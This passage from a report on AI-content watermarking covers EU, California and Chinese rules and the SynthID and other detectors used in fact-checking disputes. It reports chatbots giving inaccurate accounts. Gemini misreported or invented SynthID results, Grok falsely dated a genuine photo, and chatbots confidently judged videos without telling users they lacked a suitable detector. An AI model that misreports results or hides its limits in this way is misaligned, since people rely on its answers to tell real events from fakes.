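But the guidelines also let companies consider cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which need not include research that is still experimental. Cao and colleagues removed SynthID from all 20 pictures they attacked, but such a result would not by itself prove a breach. A regulator would also have to consider whether a sturdier watermark was available and mature enough to use. The law obliges companies to keep up with good practice, but it can't guarantee that a mark will survive. The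 guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

The guidelines list realistic synthetic speech in a specific person's voice, which includes voice cloning, as content that needs marking. They exempt spelling correction and translation. If a ministry uses AI to translate a genuine announcement, the translation doesn't need a watermark, although the AI service may add one anyway.

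The Act separately requires deployers, meaning businesses, public bodies and people who use AI systems professionally, to visibly disclose deepfakes. It defines these as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, even if they post a deepfake on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional, so in principle the duty also applies to people who make a living from fraud.

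Article 50 also requires providers to design chatbots and AI agents so that people know they are dealing with a machine. According to the guidelines, an agent must also disclose the person it acts for. Disclosure could help against an automated caller posing as a bank if the caller runs on a compliant system. It doesn't help against a fraudster who copies a chatbot's text into a message, and neither does Anthropic's rule that Claude must not deny being an AI.

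A platform that just hosts other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer under these rules, and the Commission only "strongly encourages" it to preserve marks and help viewers detect AI content. Article 50 therefore doesn't cover most of the scanning and labelling failures that Indicator found. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from deepfakes, but it gives them more choice about the method.

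The other gap is that Article 50 applies to finished AI systems, including open-source ones, but not to open models published as components for others to build on. If someone downloads such a model and makes fakes at home, the law may not require anyone to mark them.

### The Code of Practice

On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code that turns Article 50 into specific measures. Companies that sign it can show more easily that they comply, while those that don't must justify their own methods. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in July, on the 8th and 9th according to Reed Smith (2026).

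Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, start from the position that no single marking technique currently meets all four legal requirements. The code therefore normally requires two layers for images, audio and video:

- **Signed metadata**, with a timestamp where the system can supply one, recording whether AI generated or altered the file.
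- **An imperceptible watermark**, as a backup for when the metadata disappears.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. "Very short text" is exempt. The code calls for watermarks in text longer than 200 tokens, but states that they may be less reliable there than in very long text. The WhatsApp message to Fideuram's chairman was around 20 tokens, a tenth of that length. Companies may also store fingerprints or logs of their output, but can't rely on these alone.

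The two layers would not by themselves have fixed the labelling failures in Indicator's audits. A platform that ignores C2PA metadata and has no detector for the watermark would still not label content from a generator that complied with both. The code asks signatories to preserve metadata on files that users feed into their AI systems, and to state in their terms of use that deliberately removing it is prohibited. It also bans them from offering tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. But signatories that run social platforms, such as Google and Meta, are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata on those platforms.

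Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists mirroring, file format changes and screenshots among the ordinary changes that marks should survive, and says marks must also resist malicious tampering. Screenshots are a useful test of the watermark alone because they discard metadata. Companies have to test their systems before release and regularly afterwards, with independent experts where necessary. A company that prefers a different marking technique may rely on its own documented tests until recognised benchmarks exist, although regulators can review those tests. A company's choice of tests can leave out the attacks that matter most, as Google's benchmark of SynthID-O showed.

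Signatories must provide a free detector, and must open it to the public if the public may encounter the content. They may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and the police, because false or inconclusive results could mislead other people. Users can request a digitally signed copy of a result that includes a hash of the file and the time of the check. A newspaper could later use this to prove which file it checked and what the detector reported.

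Because wide access also helps attackers, the code requires security measures where uncontrolled access could compromise a watermark. But an access limit strict enough to stop patient attackers could also hinder a newsroom with hundreds of files to check.

Detectors were not widely available when the law took effect. On 12 August 2026 Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen AI companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors. Companies with older systems still had almost four months to comply, so a missing detector was not necessarily a breach.

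Even if every company offers a detector, a person with a suspicious picture doesn't know which one to try. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to solve this. They can either use a common standard to send each query to the right detector or put a publicly readable signpost in the file (IPTC, 2026).

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the marking section and 266 had signed at least one section, according to the European Commission (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, the image-generator company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia signed the marking section. TikTok, Pinterest, xAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs were not on the list. Of the six voice-cloning products that Consumer Reports tested, only Resemble AI appeared under its own name. Companies that did not sign must still obey Article 50 if it applies to them, but they have to show regulators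 by other means that their marking is good enough.

### Enforcement in the EU

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50 together with the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office is solely responsible for systems, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI systems built into very large platforms. It can demand information and carry out remote and on-site inspections.

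Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A large company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while the limit for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would be €60,000. A limit that low is a weak deterrent for a small voice-cloning service with many users.

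Anyone who suspects a violation, including a person whose voice or face appears in a fake, can complain to an authority. But a victim who has only an unmarked recording may not know which service made it. A missing mark also doesn't prove a breach, because someone may have removed it. The authority would have to test the suspected service directly, much as the auditors did.

### California and China

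California and China require platforms to do things that the EU's rules on AI labels leave voluntary. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The Act does not cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

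A law that Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2026 and added rules for large platforms. Platforms must look for provenance data that meets widely adopted standards, show users that it exists, and not knowingly strip it where this is technically feasible. These rules take effect on 1 January 2027, not in 2026 as the Post reported. All eight platforms in the Post's test removed the metadata, so they would have to change substantially to comply. The rules do not help with files that arrive without provenance data.

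China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. AI services must add visible labels to content that could mislead the public, and put a hidden notice in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and label the post if they find the notice. If the notice is missing but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, or the platform finds other signs of AI, the platform must label the post as possible or suspected synthetic content. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them, so the hidden notice can be lost as easily as any other metadata. The check for other signs of AI can catch some of those files, but it relies on AI-content detectors, so platforms may also label a genuine recording as "suspected".

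## Watermark detectors in real disputes

When a platform shows no label, viewers can now check for a watermark themselves. On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector, a free website, to the public. Selected journalists, media professionals and researchers had used an early version since May 2025. Several other companies run similar pages for their own content, and journalists have relied on these tools in disputes about politicians, an activist and the White House.

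### What the public can check

The SynthID Detector accepts images, video and audio. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that it recognises SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and that Google promises support for Apple "soon". Users have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Google confirmed to Simons (2026) that files cannot be checked without one (*Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

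ElevenLabs says it has begun to add SynthID to its audio. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) describes the detector's front page, which shows four logos, but ElevenLabs's is not among them. Someone who receives a voicemail like the ones in Marco Rubio's name can now upload the recording to the detector, but a negative result may not rule out an ElevenLabs clone.

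Google says it has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, along with 240,000 years of audio. In May 2026 it gave totals of 100 billion and 60,000 years. These totals don't measure the share of fakes that carry the watermark.

The site gives one of two answers:

- **Watermark detected** means that an AI model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file. For video and audio, the site also shows which segments contain the watermark.
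- **Watermark not detected** means that the detector found no confident signal. The file may be genuine, but it may also come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, date from before its maker adopted SynthID, or have lost its watermark through heavy editing.

Google states on the site that the tool is "not a general AI detector" and that in very rare cases it flags content that never had a watermark. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the site's documents. A positive result doesn't distinguish a wholly synthetic picture from a retouched photograph. Google's sample result uses the wording "was made or edited with Google AI" and includes a warning that the file may have changed since.

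People can also ask Gemini to check a file, but it recognises only Google's own watermarks. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives a daily limit of about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files. It also describes a third, unclear result for pictures with too little detail to watermark and for edits too small to leave a detectable mark. The page overstates what a negative result shows. It says that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the file, but later acknowledges that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. The wording on the SynthID Detector site is more accurate.

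The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reviewed five detection tools in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's verification page checks still images and audio but not video, so some journalists upload screenshots from a suspicious video instead (EBU, 2026). The page checks for both SynthID and Content Credentials, but recognises only OpenAI's content. The table compares the public tools that check for companies' own marks.

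| Tool | Whose content it recognises | Files it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, video and audio |
| Gemini | Google | Images, video under 90 seconds, audio under an hour |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI | Images and audio |
| Meta's detector | Meta | Images, video and audio |
| TikTok's preview page | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | Images and video |

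### The fake photograph of Mitch McConnell

In early July 2026 a picture spread on Reddit and X that appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. McConnell had gone to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since, which made the picture more believable. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes identified it as AI-generated after finding a SynthID watermark, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) reports that the watermark survived in the screenshots people had been sharing.

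The headlines credited Google, which developed the watermark, but the picture came from OpenAI's tools. Payne (2026) found the watermark with OpenAI's verification page and reported it in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* for another fact-checking site, Lead Stories. Because Gemini recognises only Google's content, someone who checked only with Gemini could have got a negative result even though the picture contained SynthID. The new website should prevent that mistake, since it checks for both companies' watermarks. OpenAI adopted SynthID only in May, so the same fake made in April would not have had the watermark.

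Payne also looked for other evidence. The tubes merged into one another, the skin looked waxy, the machines in the background were distorted, and no credible news outlet had reported that McConnell was on life support. Snopes likewise uses SynthID in "practically all" of its articles debunking fake images because the tool is convenient, but doesn't recommend relying on it alone.

The Next Web called this SynthID's first high-profile success, but The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) mentions that SynthID had already exposed a fake picture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, under arrest. In September the British fact-checking charity Full Fact used a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools to identify a fake photograph of the UK home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab (*AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online*, 2026).

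These cases show that the watermark can survive ordinary sharing and help to settle a public dispute, though not how often it does so.

### The genuine photograph that followed

On 12 July McConnell's office released a photograph of him holding a newspaper in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. Social media users, including the activist Laura Loomer, soon suggested that AI had generated parts of it. Others thought the photograph was from 2023, and the chatbot Grok told users that it was "the exact same one" from McConnell's recovery after a fall that year.

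The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (2026) that neither Google's tool nor OpenAI's found a watermark in the photo. A fake from another company's generator could have given the same result, so PolitiFact needed other evidence.

Matthew Stamm, who researches media forensics at Drexel University, analysed the picture's pixels with a doctoral student. Hany Farid's team at the detection company GetReal Security examined the faces, lighting and shading. Neither team found signs of AI. PolitiFact found no copy of the photograph from before 12 July, and a reporter at The Washington Post had matched the newspaper in McConnell's hand to that day's sports page. Users had treated the newspaper's blurry print as a sign of AI, but Stamm explained that distance, viewing angle and camera compression normally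 cause such blurring.

A watermark detector could do little more here, but signed metadata might have helped. Stamm noted that there is no sure way to date a photograph once someone has sent it online, because sending it can change the metadata. If the office had used a camera that signs its pictures and published the original file with a trusted timestamp, it could have offered direct evidence that the photograph wasn't from 2023.

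### Three answers about a White House picture

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had posted a version of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed.

The Intercept wanted to know whether someone had altered the picture with Google's AI. It uploaded three files to Gemini: the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. It then asked about SynthID, and repeated the check later that day. Gemini's answers conflicted:

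1. At first, Gemini reported that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of both copies of the White House picture. It described Noem's version as apparently the original. The Intercept published an article based on this result.
2. A few hours later, after Google said it couldn't reproduce the result, The Intercept asked again. Gemini didn't mention SynthID and called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". It also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, although the question was about the picture in which she was crying.
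3. Less than an hour after that, Gemini said that a SynthID analysis showed the picture was not made with Google's AI, though another company's AI might have been involved.

The White House picture had clearly been altered. It didn't match Noem's version, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, said she hadn't cried. The White House didn't deny the change, and a spokesperson replied that "the memes will continue". It was still unclear whether the altered picture contained Google's watermark.

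The Intercept sent Google the files but hadn't saved the wording of its first question. Google never explained the discrepancy. The Intercept points out that the first answer may have been a false positive, or the third a false negative.

The second answer was clearly the chatbot's error, since Gemini cited no SynthID result and described the wrong expression. The other two are harder to explain, but there are signs that the chatbot was at fault there too. The first claimed that technical markers showed the use of AI "to alter the subject's appearance". SynthID can detect a watermark but not the purpose of an edit, so Gemini must have added that part. A watermark decoder should also give the same file the same score each time, unless someone changes the software between checks. But that doesn't show which answer was right, because Gemini could have misreported either a positive or a negative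 score.

A signed record from the detector itself, which the EU's code of practice now asks signatories to provide, might have settled the question.

### Errors by the chatbot

When someone checks a file through Gemini, the chatbot has to send the right file to the detector, receive the result and report it correctly. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a wrong answer even if the watermark and the detector both work.

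Lead Stories found such a mistake in July 2026, after Gemini gave contradictory answers about a video. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* describes how Schenk tested Gemini with files of known origin. He had Gemini generate a picture of a robot and animate it. He also took a photograph and recorded a short video of a person. In each of four chats, he uploaded one file and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded its real or synthetic counterpart and asked again.

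Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second every time, so four of the eight answers were wrong, with two false positives and two missed watermarks. Several of Schenk's colleagues reproduced the problem with other files. It also occurred when the first file was a picture and the second a video.

During each check, Gemini briefly displayed a message that it was contacting a verification tool, so Schenk suspected that the results got mixed up between that tool and the chatbot's reply. The problem was especially troublesome for fact-checkers, who might upload a suspicious picture and its supposed original to the same chat. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had released a fix worldwide, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this.

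This fault doesn't fully explain the Levy Armstrong case. Gemini's first answer in that case gave different results for files in the same chat, whereas in Schenk's tests it repeated one result for everything. Still, his experiment shows that a wrong answer from Gemini doesn't prove that SynthID failed.

Chatbots cause a different problem when they judge a file without a suitable detector. In January 2026, Chomnalez and Marchl (*AI Fools Itself*, 2026) tested Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for NewsGuard with 20 Sora videos that promoted false claims. They used a free tool to remove the visible, moving Sora logo from each video. They then asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video, which gave 40 answers per chatbot.

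| Chatbot | Failures with the visible logo removed | Failures with the visible logo present |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0 of 40 |

Chomnalez and Marchl counted a refusal to judge the video as a failure, so not every failure was a false statement, but some answers were confidently wrong. ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. Even with the logo in place, Grok attributed one video to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

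OpenAI had not yet adopted SynthID and Gemini could check only for Google's watermark, so these failures are not evidence against SynthID. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT couldn't determine whether content was AI-generated. But the chatbots seldom explained this limit to users. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%.

Gemini did much better with pictures from Google's own Nano Banana Pro, recognising all five after Chomnalez and Marchl had removed the visible marks. Five successes are consistent with a true rate as low as 55%, but they suggest why users may trust Gemini too much. When asked "Is this real?", Gemini may give a sound answer about a Google picture and a guess about another company's video, and the two replies can sound equally certain. Full Fact advises people to look beyond chatbots for credible, primary sources.

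### Positive results for apparently real photographs

Google's new website lets people check a file without a chatbot. Two weeks after its launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that politicians had shared five images that Google's detector flagged as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said they were not made or edited with AI. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

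A result like this may be a false positive, or it may mean that an assistant retouched the photograph with an AI tool without telling the politician. The politician's denial can't rule out the second explanation. Either way, as with a forged watermark, a hostile reader could use the result to dismiss a picture of a real event.

Five disputed images are too few to estimate a false positive rate, but even a low rate can affect many people. Google says its checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handle more than a million requests a day. If half of those requests were for unwatermarked files, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 500 false alarms a day.

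### Cropped pictures and photographs of screens

Small tests have also found that watermarks can disappear without a deliberate removal attack. The EBU found that SynthID's detector missed a Google AI image after someone photographed it on a screen. In eWeek's test, Gemini recognised a cropped image from Google's AI, and OpenAI's page recognised a ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it.

That last result seems to conflict with the McConnell case, in which the watermark survived repeated screenshots. Each test involved very few pictures, so the difference could come from the picture, the screenshot or changes to the detector. The amount of material around the image may matter too. Google advises people to crop a screenshot tightly before checking it, and not to upload a collage.

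Meta's detector missed some of the company's own pictures after they were cropped, according to a Reuters analysis described by the EBU. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. This is a serious weakness for someone checking a suspicious portrait, because people often crop pictures before sharing them.

Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, one tool in the EBU's review, looks for statistical traces of AI generation, so it could in principle help with files that never had a watermark. The EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version, and Nvidia intends the full product for broadcasters and other professionals.

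The coverage problem would remain even if watermarks became much harder to damage. The full headline of Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) adds that the technology "doesn't solve AI misinformation".

### What a result means for 1,000 suspicious files

A hypothetical example shows why a positive result can be strong evidence while a negative one is weak. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 suspicious files, of which 400 are synthetic and 600 genuine. Half of the synthetic files come from generators that add a watermark the newsroom can check. The detector can still read 90% of those watermarks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

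| Type of file | Number | Watermark detected | No watermark detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, from a watermarking generator | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Synthetic, from another generator | 200 | About 0 | About 200 |
| Genuine | 600 | About 0.6 | About 599.4 |

More than 99% of the positive results are correct. But of the roughly 819 files in which the detector finds no watermark, about 220 (27%) are synthetic. Since 40% of all the files are synthetic, a negative result makes a fake less likely but leaves considerable doubt.

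Making the watermark impossible to remove would help little. The detector would find all 200 watermarked fakes, but 25% of the files it reported as clean would still be synthetic. If 90% of the fakes instead came from generators that add a watermark, and the detector could still read only 90% of the watermarks, that share would fall to about 11%. In this example, persuading more companies to add detectable watermarks helps far more than making existing ones more durable.

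A positive result is harder to interpret if people also use AI to edit genuine photographs. Suppose 60 of the 600 genuine files had been harmlessly corrected with a tool that adds a watermark, and the detector found 90% of those watermarks. It would correctly flag 54 more files, and about 23% of all flagged files would then show real events.

An unreliable chatbot could also introduce errors. If it reversed 5% of the detector's original answers at random, it would report about 30 genuine files as watermarked, whereas the detector alone would flag fewer than one. These false reports would make up about 14% of the chatbot's positive answers.

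The newsroom also can't assume that impersonators choose generators at random. If they avoided watermarking services, and only 10% of the synthetic files came from such services, 38% of the clean files would still be synthetic. The newsroom started with 40%, so a clean result would barely change its estimate.
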